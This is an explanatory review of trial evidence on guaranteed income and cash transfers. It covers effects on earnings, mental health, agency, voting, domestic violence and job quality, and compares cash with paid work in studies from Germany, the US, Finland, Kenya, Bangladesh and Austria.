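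Economists' standard measure for comparing policies like this is the marginal value of public funds, which is what a policy is worth to the people it helps divided by its cost to the government after any change in tax revenue. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' lower earnings reduce tax revenue, mostly from payroll tax, by about 4 cents for each dollar paid. Giving a recipient a dollar therefore costs taxpayers $1.04, so each public dollar buys about 96 cents of benefit. Other cash programs for low-income households provide about as much benefit per dollar.

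The loss is small because low-paid workers pay little tax on each extra dollar they earn. But the method also counts the $3,200 a year in lost household earnings as no loss to recipients, on the grounds that they chose free time of equal value. This assumes that recipients' choices are the right measure of their welfare, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks work is valuable to society, or good for people in ways they don't foresee, would arrive at a lower figure.

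The estimate also leaves out any long-run effect on recipients' children, which could raise it considerably if the money improved their later health or earnings. Early evidence of such gains is weak. Miller and colleagues found no improvement in children's health, although children in recipients' households were somewhat more likely to be up to date with their vaccinations. Vivalt and colleagues summarize another paper from the same study, which found that parents spent more on their children but reported more developmental difficulties and stress in them, perhaps because the parents were watching more closely. Children's school results did not substantially improve.

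## Why do mental health gains fade in some trials and last in others?

In Texas and Illinois, recipients were less stressed than controls for about a year, and then the difference disappeared even though the payments continued. None of the other main trials shows such a clear loss. Stockton's second-year result was not statistically significant, but the gap in distress was almost as wide at the last payment as a year earlier. In Finland, researchers surveyed participants only once, near the end of the second year, so nobody knows whether the gain had been growing or shrinking.

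Two newer trials found gains that lasted. In Georgia, a program gave Black women a guaranteed income for two years. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that recipients had less mental distress and slept better than a comparison group after both 12 and 24 months. According to *Addressing Nutrition And Food Insecurity Among Black Households In Georgia* (2026), the program's effect on food security grew from the first year to the second, whereas in Texas and Illinois the effect shrank. The other trial, in Germany, is the best comparison with Texas and Illinois because its payments were about as large and lasted as long.

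### Three years of €1,200 a month in Germany

Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that supports basic income, paid 107 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, from spring 2021 to spring 2024. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that about 140,000 private donors provided the money and lists a total of 122 recipients. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) presents the main results, and a March 2026 revision follows participants for 18 months after the last payment.

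More than two million people registered for the trial. The researchers limited it to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and did not receive long-term unemployment benefits. For these people, the payment raised monthly income by 46 to 110 percent. The researchers sorted applicants into blocks of 32 people with similar mental health, finances, political attitudes and other characteristics. They randomly drew two recipients from each of 53 blocks, plus one more recipient, and the other 1,580 people formed the control group.

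Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no effect on employment in either surveys or administrative records, and a small shift to part-time work that was not statistically significant. But a simple calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on employment, so their trial could easily have missed a fall of 4 points, the size of the one in Texas and Illinois.

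The effects on wellbeing were much larger than in the American trials.

| Effect on recipients, in standard deviations | During the payments | 6 months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.31* | 0.26* | 0.28* |
| Purpose in life | 0.25* | 0.31* | 0.31* |
| General life satisfaction | 0.35* | 0.21 | 0.28* |
| Satisfaction with sleep | 0.29* | 0.23 | 0.28* |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.55* | 0.14 | 0.13 |
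| Satisfaction with work | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

The mental health score combines a five-question depression screening test with five questions from the Perceived Stress Scale, which the Texas and Illinois team also used. An improvement of 0.31 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the control group to better mental health than about 62 percent of that group. This improvement is three times the first-year effect on stress in Texas and Illinois, and it stayed roughly constant for three years.

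### How solid is the German result?

Bohmann and colleagues measured each person's change since the first survey, but recipients happened to start the trial with slightly lower wellbeing than controls. People who start low tend to recover a little anyway, so some of the gain measured this way may not be due to the payments. When they compared the two groups' scores directly instead, the effect on their combined index of mental health and wellbeing fell from 0.38 to 0.27 standard deviations. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two.

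Dropout makes the evidence that the gains outlasted the payments weaker than the evidence for gains during them. Every recipient kept answering while the payments lasted, and more than nine in ten controls answered at least one of the six surveys. Rough Lee bounds for mental health in this period run from about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so uneven dropout could not have produced the whole effect. Eighteen months after the payments, 93 percent of recipients answered but only 70 percent of controls. The bounds then run from about 0.2 standard deviations worse to 0.7 better. The worst case is unlikely, because controls who missed surveys had started with much the same mental health as those who answered.

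The team's public plan did not list these survey measures, although the researchers finalized the survey before the draw and analyzed every wellbeing question in it. The plan did include hair samples as a physical measure of stress, but too few participants sent them in.

Even with these weaknesses, chance can't explain the difference between the two trials. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on mental health in Germany runs from 0.16 to 0.45 standard deviations. In Texas and Illinois, the results for 2022 and 2023 rule out an improvement larger than about 0.03 standard deviations.

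### Getting used to a higher income

People tend to get used to better or worse circumstances, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. A raise feels good at first, but the pleasure fades as the new salary becomes normal.

Six months into the payments in the German trial, recipients were 0.68 standard deviations more satisfied with their income than controls. By the end, the difference had fallen to 0.35. But their gains in mental health, sense of purpose and satisfaction with sleep barely changed over the same period, so people can get used to extra money without losing its mental health benefits.

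Adaptation is also a weaker explanation of the Texas and Illinois results than it first appears. Food security and stress both improved there in the first year, and then both gains faded. The food security questions are about events, such as whether food ran out before there was money to buy more. Getting used to having more money would not make people run out of food more often. By the third year, recipients had trouble affording food about as often as controls did, which suggests that something in their circumstances had changed.

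Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players about their wellbeing years after large wins. According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from the Swedish Institute for Social Research (SOFI), the survey had separate questions on happiness, life satisfaction, and symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep. Winners' mental health was no better, but they were still more satisfied with their lives, which is evidence against complete adaptation.

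In Sweden, though, life satisfaction rose by only 0.034 standard deviations for each $100,000 received, according to Bohmann and colleagues. At that rate, the full German payment of €43,200 would have raised it by less than 0.02, yet the German researchers found an increase of 0.35.

Part of the gap comes from how fast people spend the money. A winner who spreads $100,000 evenly over 20 years has about $420 a month, roughly a third of the German payment. If the effect depends on monthly spending, the Swedish figure implies a German effect of about 0.1, still far below the measured one. A lottery winner also gets all the money at once, so they don't have to worry about payments ending, but they do have to decide how to invest or spend it. Bohmann and colleagues argue that a monthly payment fits into an ordinary budget and keeps reminding people that they are secure. They cite Christian Raschke's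 2019 study of German lottery winners, which found signs of worse mental health after a win. Other lottery studies found improvements, so it is plausible but unproven that regular payments work better than prizes.

### The pandemic and the last payment

Federal relief also went to controls, but its timing suggests that it did not hide the effect of the payments in Texas and Illinois. The last two relief checks arrived in the first months of the trial, when recipients felt better than controls, and the difference disappeared after the checks had stopped. In Stockton, relief probably helped controls catch up financially, but recipients remained less distressed than controls until the payments ended.

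The pandemic may instead have made the early gains in Texas and Illinois larger. Extra cash helps most when people would otherwise go short, as the Kenyan payments did in the hungry months. The first year of the Texas and Illinois payments ran from November 2020 to October 2021, when many people had lost work or feared losing it. As the economy recovered, the control group needed less help. By the later surveys, control households' incomes had grown so much that the payment had fallen from about 40 percent of household income to about 24 percent, or about 17 percent after subtracting what recipients' households no longer earned. This could explain why the improvements in both food security and stress faded. But it doesn't explain why the gains in Germany, where payments also began during the pandemic, lasted after it ended.

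Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients in Texas and Illinois grew anxious as the end of the payments approached and they prepared to live on less. This may help explain why stress was slightly higher among recipients in the third year, if that difference is real. It does not explain the second year well, because recipients still had 12 to 24 months of payments left. German recipients also knew when their money would stop, and their mental health did not dip in the final surveys. In Georgia, recipients were less distressed than the comparison group even at 24 months, when their two years of payments were complete. In Kenya, the transfers reduced depression about as much among recipients with only a few months of payments left as among neighbors with a decade to go.

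People may worry more about the payments ending if they have no savings. Recipients in Germany saved €447 a month more than the control group, or about €16,000 over three years. In Texas and Illinois, recipients' savings rose only slightly, and their debts rose too.

### How far the money stretched

Recipients in the German trial felt better throughout, even though they owed about as much as controls and spent no more on housing. These results don't support the idea that gains fade because payments are too small to change the things that cause lasting stress, such as debt or bad housing. Besides saving, the German recipients spent €188 more a month on travel and €37 more on leisure, gave more to relatives and charities, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. They may also have slept longer, though the size of that effect depends on the method. In Texas and Illinois, neither sleep nor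 time with friends measurably increased.

Miller and colleagues think recipients may have taken on higher rents and monthly debt payments that became hard to keep up. Someone who moves to an apartment that costs $300 more a month has a better home but also a larger bill to worry about. After a year or so, much of the $1,000 may already have been committed to such bills. Recipients may also have come under growing pressure to share the money with partners and relatives.

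Bohmann and colleagues emphasize household size most as an explanation. Each German recipient lived alone and had the full €1,200 to spend. The $1,000 in Texas and Illinois went to households with an average of three people, or about $333 each. This per-person figure overstates the difference, since people who live together share rent and children cost less than adults. The German researchers also cite a program in Uganda in which cash did not improve the mental health of adolescent girls who had to spend it on their families' basic needs.

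The payments helped the German participants more, even though the Americans were poorer and an extra dollar should matter more to poor people. Only 58 percent of the Americans had a job at the start, compared with 94 percent of the Germans, and the American households owned little or nothing after debts. Bohmann and colleagues argue that urgent needs can use up a payment before it changes anyone's life. Germany's public health insurance and other benefits cover many of the costs that fall on poor Americans, which leaves more of the cash for things people choose.

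Little research has directly tested the household explanation, appealing as it is. By the last survey of the payment period, about a third of the German participants no longer lived alone. If sharing a home wiped out the benefit, the average effect should have shrunk by up to a third. It didn't visibly shrink, but the sample is too small to rule out a decline of that size. In Finland, the effect did not clearly differ between people with and without children.

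Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that recipients in Texas and Illinois lost the psychological benefits of a job because they worked less. This is unlikely to be a main cause. About 4 in 100 recipients were out of work because of the payments. For them alone to cancel a gain of 0.1 standard deviations across the whole group, each would have had to get worse by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to go from average mental health to the bottom 1 percent.

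Research from poorer countries supports the idea that the size of a transfer matters. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) pooled 45 studies with 116,999 participants and found that, after an average of two years, cash had improved subjective wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. Larger transfers, whether measured in absolute terms or relative to people's previous income, had larger effects. Effects still visible after two years suggest that people had not fully adapted to the money, but more research is needed on effects after five years or longer, according to an earlier version of the review. That version also found that the average effect on people who did not get the money was close to zero, so the gains apparently didn't come at their neighbors' expense.

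A newer meta-analysis by Crosta and colleagues (2025), which Miller and colleagues summarize, covers 72 trials of unconditional transfers in low- and middle-income countries. The median payment was $29 a month, and psychological wellbeing improved by about 0.1 standard deviations.

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Romero and colleagues found smaller effects in rich countries (0.067 standard deviations) than in poorer ones (0.115). They attribute part of the difference to the kinds of program each group runs. Compared with these averages, the German trial looks more unusual than the one in Texas and Illinois. Its effect of 0.31 is more than four times the average for rich countries, and it comes from 107 recipients.

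### Grateful recipients and disappointed controls

People in the German control group had answered a public call that offered winners €1,200 a month, and they filled in regular surveys after missing out. The Texas and Illinois invitations had not mentioned the $1,000 payments. Disappointment in the German control group, or recipients' delight at winning, could therefore make the German effect look larger even if the money itself did equally little in both trials.

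Bohmann and colleagues looked for signs that disappointment among the controls had driven the results. The controls' mental health scores hardly changed during the trial, while recipients' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The controls became slightly less satisfied with their lives, but so did similar people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large national survey. This is good evidence that disappointment did not drive the results for life satisfaction. The evidence is weaker for stress and depression, which the panel comparison did not cover.

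Recipients were no more likely than controls to support a universal basic income, and their reports about their work matched official records. These checks make it less likely that recipients were trying to promote the policy. They do little to rule out bias from gratitude, because a grateful person can report their working hours accurately and still describe their mood as better than it is.

The changes over time are more persuasive evidence that the answers didn't just reflect general gratitude, which should have raised them all together. The effect on satisfaction with income fell by half, while the effect on satisfaction with work rose from almost nothing in the first 18 months to about 0.24 standard deviations in the second 18.

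One of Bohmann and colleagues' arguments is weak. They reason that if such biases were important, the American trial would also have shown a positive result, because its links to the basic income debate were equally public. But the American researchers had designed their invitations to prevent disappointment, so this kind of bias would produce a difference between the trials.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

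Adaptation, pandemic relief and the approaching end of the payments each conflict with at least one important piece of evidence. Three other explanations remain, and more than one could be true. The money in Texas and Illinois may have been spread over too many people and new bills. It may have helped mainly while the pandemic made life hard. Or biased answers may have inflated the effect found in Germany.

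The quickest test would use existing data. Miller and colleagues compared participants by income, age, health, insurance and state, but not by household size. If the drop in stress lasted among participants who lived alone without children, that would strongly support the German explanation. If it faded for them too, household size could not be the reason. Examining rent and debt more closely would also help, because if the commitments explanation is right, stress should have come back soonest among people whose fixed monthly bills had risen most.

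Researchers would need to start payments at different times for different groups to test the role of hardship. If stress always returned after about a year of payments, something about receiving the money would be responsible. If the benefit instead grew when jobs were scarce and shrank when they were plentiful, hardship would be the better explanation. In that case, a payment that seemed useless in good times could still help during a slump.

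Checking for bias would require a larger German trial that compares survey answers with health records and has a control group that never hears about the €1,200. Finland's registers show that using health records is feasible, but the German trial's 107 recipients are too few to detect a modest change in prescriptions or doctor visits.

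## Do recipients gain more control over their lives?

Supporters of unconditional cash often argue that its main benefit is freedom, because a secure income gives people more choices. Researchers call this agency, a person's ability to make choices about their own life and act on them. It includes feelings, such as confidence in the future or a sense of being in control, and actions, such as turning down a bad job, leaving a partner, starting a business or voting.

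Researchers measure the feeling of control with survey questions. They can sometimes measure actions with official records, such as Finland's registers of votes and changes of address, but they usually have to ask people about job applications and business plans.

Payments should change feelings more easily than actions. Money in the bank can make someone more confident the same day, but moving requires an affordable apartment, and getting a better job requires an employer willing to hire them. Major decisions are also rare, so even a real change in confidence produces few of them. Suppose people quit a bad job only when their confidence is very high, and 2 percent reach that point in a given year. If a payment raised everyone's confidence by 0.2 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 3.2 percent (assuming confidence follows a bell curve), and most trials would miss an increase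 of about one person in a hundred.

Deciding which actions count as signs of agency is also hard. West and Castro measured agency in Stockton by changes in employment status and found no significant effect. By that measure, a recipient who quits a miserable job has lost agency, at least until they find another. And some people benefit from being able to leave a job or a marriage even if they stay, because a boss or husband who knows they could go treats them better.

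### Confidence and voting in Finland

Finland's phone survey at the end of the trial included questions about confidence and trust. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health (2019) published the answers.

| | Recipients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or quite strong confidence in their own future | 58% | 46% |
| Strong or quite strong confidence in their own finances | 42% | 30% |
| Strong or quite strong confidence that they can influence society | 29% | 23% |
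| Trust in other people (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Trust in politicians (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 3.8 |

A later analysis of the survey, reported by The Nomad Today, looked at how confident people were that they could influence their own lives, finances and job prospects. Recipients averaged 3.2 on a five-point scale, and the control group averaged 2.9.

The survey's low and uneven response rate is a problem here, as it was for mental health, because confident people may have been more willing to respond. In *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), the ministry and Kela say they cannot be certain that the basic income caused the differences in wellbeing.

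According to the Big Issue, recipients also said that a basic income made them more likely to accept a job or start a business. However, they worked no more than the control group in the first year.

Researchers also interviewed 81 recipients. Many felt more autonomous, and some had started volunteering or caring for a relative. Others felt pressure to find a job because they were in the experiment. Helena Blomberg-Kroll, who led the interviews, concluded that people who were already active became more so, but that the basic income did not solve the problems of those who started in difficult circumstances.

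The registers show little change in major decisions. About 22 percent of the people in the trial moved home in a typical year. Salokangas and colleagues estimate that the basic income raised that share by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and they found no effect on having children. Another study, using different methods, found fewer births among female recipients. Women who had received the basic income were 1.9 percentage points more likely than controls to move in the two years after it ended, but this is one of many comparisons. Salokangas and colleagues conclude that two years of basic income did not increase people's autonomy enough to change major decisions.

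Voting is the best evidence of a change in behavior. Finland held municipal elections in April 2017, three months after the first payments. In *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen matched people in the trial to electronic voting records. They could match only 655 of the 2,000 recipients because many polling districts still used paper, but inclusion didn't depend on willingness to answer a survey.

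In the control group, 36 percent voted. Turnout among recipients was 2.9 percentage points higher, but this difference is not quite statistically significant, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 6 points. The researchers had expected the payment to matter most to people who vote sometimes, because committed non-voters wouldn't be swayed and regular voters would vote anyway. They used age, education, income and other characteristics to predict how likely each person was to vote. Among the half of people in the middle of that range, turnout rose by 6.5 points, which is statistically significant but amounts to only about 21 extra voters. They found no clear effect among the people least or most likely to vote.

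The effect seems to have outlasted the payments. For the middle group, it was 4.9 points in the April 2019 parliamentary elections and 3.3 points in 2021, when it was no longer significant.

Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who were unemployed for most of 2017, while the estimate for those who mostly had jobs was slightly negative. If extra money had caused the rise, it should have been largest among recipients who found work, because they kept the €560 on top of their wages. This doesn't rule out money as the cause, since the gap between the two estimates could be chance and nearly all recipients had received a double payment in January. Still, Hirvonen and colleagues think the way the state treated people is the more likely cause. Some political scientists expect the supervision that comes with conditional benefits to draw people into public life, while others expect it to teach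 them that officials don't listen to people like them. The Finnish result favors the second view. Alonso de Andrade, Ylikännö and Kangas, in *Increased Trust in the Finnish UBI Experiment*, similarly argue that screening people for benefits stigmatizes them and weakens their trust in institutions.

The survey offers some support for this explanation. Recipients' trust in parliament was 0.17 standard deviations higher than controls', and their sense that they had been able to influence social issues was 0.23 higher. When Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted the answers to resemble everyone in the trial, the gains in trust in parliament and politicians among the sometimes-voters remained significant, but the gain in sense of influence did not.

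In Texas and Illinois, the research team found no clear change in recipients' political views or participation. That money came from nonprofits and mostly didn't change how people dealt with the benefit system, so the two results are compatible.

### Time, planning and risk in Stockton

West and Castro's team conducted 105 interviews in Stockton. The first 36 were 20-minute conversations with recipients as they joined. Halfway through the first year, the team interviewed 35 recipients and 15 people in the control group for one to two hours each. They planned 60 more interviews for 2020 but stopped after 19, because the pandemic and wildfires had made participation a burden.

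Many recipients described having more time. People who need every hour's pay for the next bill can't easily give up a shift. With $500 a month, they helped with homework, saw relatives and returned to art they had abandoned. They also took risks that had been too dangerous when they couldn't miss a paycheck. A man called Kent quit his job to be free for an internship, knowing that the payment would support him until the internship came through. Another recipient, Brendan, said he would not put himself through minimum wage work again.

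Some women had less choice. June was supervising remote schooling for four children while caring for her sick father in a small apartment. She missed working in management, but the job had not paid enough to justify the risk of bringing COVID home. The $500 helped her stay home and care for her family. It did not provide school or elder care, so her choice was partly forced.

*Exploring SEED* (Miller, Martin and colleagues, 2021) draws on 14 interviews with recipients who had agreed to tell their stories publicly. One of them, Danielle, said the money had motivated her and her husband to clear their debts, and he began asking for every Saturday shift he could get. She and Kent both sound more in control of their lives, although her household took on more paid work and his gave up a job. Other recipients felt watched. People criticized Lorrine for buying a video game for her son, who looked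 after his sister while Lorrine worked.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how cash can widen someone's choices, including in ways a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how common those effects were. Kent credits the payment for his internship, but nobody knows whether he would have found another way without it, and the team interviewed too few people in the control group to see how often similar people took similar risks. Recipients also knew they were speaking to the program's evaluators or, in the public interviews, to an audience. In their abstract, West and Castro report "greater agency to explore new opportunities" and describe the study as causal evidence of better health and finances. The claim about agency rests on the interviews, because the one statistical test of it found no effect.

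### More interest than action in Texas and Illinois

Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but did not clearly start more businesses. Some moved to a different local labor market, but on average recipients did not end up in places with measurably better work. Marriage and divorce rates did not change overall, which could mean that the money had little influence on couples or that it helped some to marry and others to separate.

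This gap between interest and action has several possible explanations. A thousand dollars a month may be too little to open a business in Dallas or Chicago, and people who knew the money would end after three years had reason to be careful. Vivalt and colleagues favor a third explanation, that recipients may have used their freedom in many different ways. They argue that the main benefit is greater choice, even if few people use the money for any one purpose. That is plausible, but hard to test. If 2% of recipients move, 2% go back to college and 2% leave a partner, a trial of 1,000 recipients is too small to detect any of these changes. The largest measured change in behavior was that people worked less.

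### Violence at home in Kenya

A woman who depends on her husband's income may be unable to leave him, so cash could matter more to her than to someone with a wage. The clearest evidence comes from GiveDirectly's earlier trial in Siaya, where a lottery also decided whether the husband or the wife received the money. Haushofer, Shapiro and two colleagues later reported that physical violence against wives fell whichever spouse received it, but that sexual violence fell clearly only when the wife did.

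Paying husbands also helped, which suggests that the money did not work only by making it easier for women to leave. Less strain over money probably explains part of the fall in physical violence. The result for sexual violence fits the idea that a wife with her own income is more able to refuse. Physical violence also seems to have fallen among neighbors who received nothing, and neither explanation easily accounts for that. These results depend on women's willingness to report violence to an interviewer.

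### Does cash give workers bargaining power?

The political philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that a basic income gives people "the power to say no". Someone who must take the first job offered has to accept low pay, bad hours or a bullying manager. With a basic income, they can afford to refuse and wait, and employers then have to offer something better.

Suppose Dana, the worker on $15 an hour, has $2,000 in savings and needs $2,000 a month to live. If she quits, she probably can't claim unemployment benefits, so she has one month to find another job. With an extra $1,000 a month, her savings last two months. She can turn down a poor offer in the fifth week, or tell her current manager she will leave unless her schedule improves.

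Recipients in Texas and Illinois seemed to use this ability to wait, since they stayed out of work longer and applied for fewer jobs. But the jobs they got were no better.

A rough calculation suggests that the jobs people gave up were fairly ordinary, not mainly the worst ones. About four in a hundred recipients were out of work because of the payments. If they would otherwise have held jobs one standard deviation worse than average, their absence alone would have raised average job quality among the remaining workers by about 0.06 standard deviations, but the trial ruled out a rise of more than 0.022.

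Defenders of the bargaining argument can reply that payments to scattered individuals could not have changed what employers offer. The 1,000 recipients lived in 19 counties with millions of other workers. A warehouse manager sets one wage for everyone and doesn't know which applicant has an extra $1,000 a month. If that applicant turns down the job, the next one will probably take it. Employers would have to improve their offers only if many workers could refuse at once.

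This explains well why employers didn't raise pay, but it only partly defends the argument. Some employers already treat workers better than others do, so people with more time to search should be more likely to find one of them, even if no employer changes anything. That did not happen on any measurable scale. Perhaps there were too few better jobs, or they required qualifications that recipients lacked. In either case, a lack of time to search was not the main thing keeping recipients out of good jobs.

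The Kenyan experiment comes closer to the test defenders want, because it paid every adult in the villages. Farm wages rose there, but the lowest wage people would accept barely changed, so a greater ability to refuse work can explain only a small part of the increase.

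## What does paid work give people that cash does not?

Most recipients in the cash trials who had jobs kept them, so the trials provide little evidence about what people miss when they lose their work but keep their income. Researchers have studied that question in a refugee camp, in an Austrian town, and through long-running German and British surveys.

### Marienthal and the five hidden benefits of a job

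During the Great Depression, the factory that dominated Marienthal, in Lower Austria, shut down and most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the town and published their account in 1933. They sorted the unemployed into four types: unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic. One woman told them she longed to go back to the factory, adding, "It's not only for the money."

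Jahoda later theorized from what the team had seen that a job has five "latent" benefits besides the obvious one, pay. A job gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognized place in society and keeps them active. If Jahoda was right, a payment that fully replaced a lost wage would still leave a person worse off in these five ways.

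The psychologist David Fryer objected that these losses can't explain all the harm of unemployment. *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, summarizes his argument that unemployed people also suffer because they lose control over their lives. The disagreement matters for cash transfers because a secure income could restore some control but can't easily supply a shared purpose.

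The Marienthal study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing wages, because the residents lost both together. Kasy and Lehner (2025) also point out in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* that the original team had no comparison group.

### The same money with and without a job

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work from those of money by paying some people to work and giving others the same amount without a job. They ran the trial among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. The refugees have no legal right to work there, and only 11 percent of the participants had worked in the previous month. On a standard screening questionnaire, 78 percent had at least some depression.

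The researchers recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45, five from each of 149 blocks of the camps. About 30 percent were women. The researchers assigned each block by lottery to one of three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | Weekly pay | Work | Effect on psychosocial index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | None | |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | None | +0.06, not significant |
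| Job | 415 | About 450 taka | About 3 days a week, 2.5 hours a day | +0.21 |

All three groups answered a five-minute survey each week. The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbors were doing, such as napping, eating or sitting at a tea stall. Workers were told that the information would help charities plan their services. Everyone offered the job accepted it, and at least 98 percent completed their work each week.

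The index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability, all measured in standard deviations. The job improved all seven. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a separate program that gave mothers in the same camps 44 weekly counseling sessions. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

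The researchers estimate that the cash at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week, and the median participant had no savings. Yet the cash clearly improved only life satisfaction, which also rose among people given the job. The estimated effect of the cash is imprecise, but the difference between the effects of the job and the cash is highly significant.

Hussam and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that workers gave cheerful answers just to impress their employers. The cash group had as much reason to be grateful, and a desire to impress should also have raised workers' life satisfaction more than the cash group's, but it didn't. Their best evidence is what workers did after the eight weeks.

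The researchers offered each worker one more week of the job and asked what wage they would accept. They then drew a wage at random and held people to their answers, which gave everyone a reason to be honest. About 70 percent of workers were willing to do the week for nothing. The researchers next offered these people 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most turned it down, so about 55 percent of all workers gave up money in order to work unpaid. (The paper's abstract puts this share at 66 percent, but the detailed figures imply 55.)

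The researchers had told participants that no more work would follow, though some may still have hoped that a week of unpaid work would lead to a paid job. Six weeks after the trial, former workers were no more likely than the cash group to expect a job. A certificate of employment, which a random half of the participants received, did not improve their wellbeing.

### Why the job helped

Work days varied from week to week, and wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since a person had last worked, so simply being on the payroll doesn't explain the gain.

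Company explains little of the gain from work. The refugees already talked to an average of 14 adults a day, and the job added about half a conversation, mostly on days off. Relief from boredom doesn't seem to explain the gain either, because people who had been more idle before the trial gained no more than others. To test the value of a schedule, the researchers gave some workers a calendar of their work days and told the rest their days week by week. The calendar made no difference, though even workers without one had more structure than people with no job.

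The clearest sign of why work helped was in how people saw their place in the family. The survey asked them to rank themselves against the relative who contributed most, who counted as a 10. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than the cash group did, and almost all of the difference came from men, whose rankings rose with the job and fell with cash alone. Depression fell sharply among men with jobs and rose slightly among men who got only cash, while women improved modestly with either. Hussam and colleagues treat these differences between men and women as suggestive.

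The pattern makes sense in a conservative community that expects men to provide for their families. This limits how far the result applies elsewhere, since the advantage of a job over cash may be smaller where fewer people see earning as a man's duty. The participants had also said they wanted work, where almost none was available, and the job was short, part-time and for a considerate employer. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept.

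### A guaranteed job in the same Austrian town

In October 2020 the public employment service began offering a job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The program ran until March 2024 with a budget of €7.4 million. After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. Full-time pay started at about €1,500 a month. Nobody refused the job, although people could do so without losing their benefits.

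One participant, Werner V., was 60 and had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. In the program, he worked with the local museum to document Marienthal's history.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, health, education and similar characteristics. A lottery decided which member of each pair would start work four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had started, the researchers surveyed both groups using a scale based on Jahoda's theory.

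| Part of the scale (0 to 1, higher is better) | Early group | Late group | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Whole scale | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.001 |

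The result for the whole scale is strong, but nearly a third of the gain comes from financial strain, which depends on pay. All five latent benefits moved in the direction Jahoda would expect. Only the effect on recognition is individually significant at the usual 5 percent level, and it would narrowly miss on a two-sided test. Kasy and Lehner conclude that there were "large positive effects" on time structure and collective purpose, but 43 survey answers are too few to support that claim.

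Participants also rated their general wellbeing higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.58. Anxiety and depression did not clearly change. A year later, when both groups had completed the program's first months, the researchers compared them with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Participants again scored higher on Jahoda's benefits and social status, but not clearly better on anxiety or depression. This comparison is less reliable because only 30 percent of the people in the other towns answered the survey.

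The jobs also raised incomes, from an average of €888 a month in the late group to €1,280 in the early group. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the job from that of the money. They doubt that €390 a month explains such large effects, citing an American trial in which one-time payments did little for wellbeing. But €390 is a 44 percent increase, close to the smallest in the German basic income trial, where cash did improve wellbeing, so the money could account for a good part of the gain in Austria too.

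The program raised employment as intended. Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 in the other towns. Subsidized jobs accounted for nearly all of the difference. Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise, so the new jobs don't appear to have displaced existing ones.

Up to the end of 2022, the job guarantee program added €388 a month per participant to public spending, and participants' incomes rose by €390. Raising their benefits by the same amount would have cost the state about as much without giving them work.

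### When unemployed people become pensioners

If a job matters partly because other people expect adults to have one, unemployed people should feel better once nobody expects it of them. Retirement tests this, because a person who has been out of work for years and then starts drawing a pension spends their days much as before but no longer counts as unemployed.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel to follow people from year to year as they retired. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years, life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10 when they retired. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, it stayed at 7.2. The rise among the unemployed was about 0.17 standard deviations and closed a third of the gap between the two groups.

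The three researchers explain it with a theory of identity from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In this theory, people see themselves as members of a social category, such as "working age" or "retired", and feel worse when they don't meet the expectations that come with it. An unemployed person of 59 is still expected to work, while a pensioner of 61 with the same routine is not.

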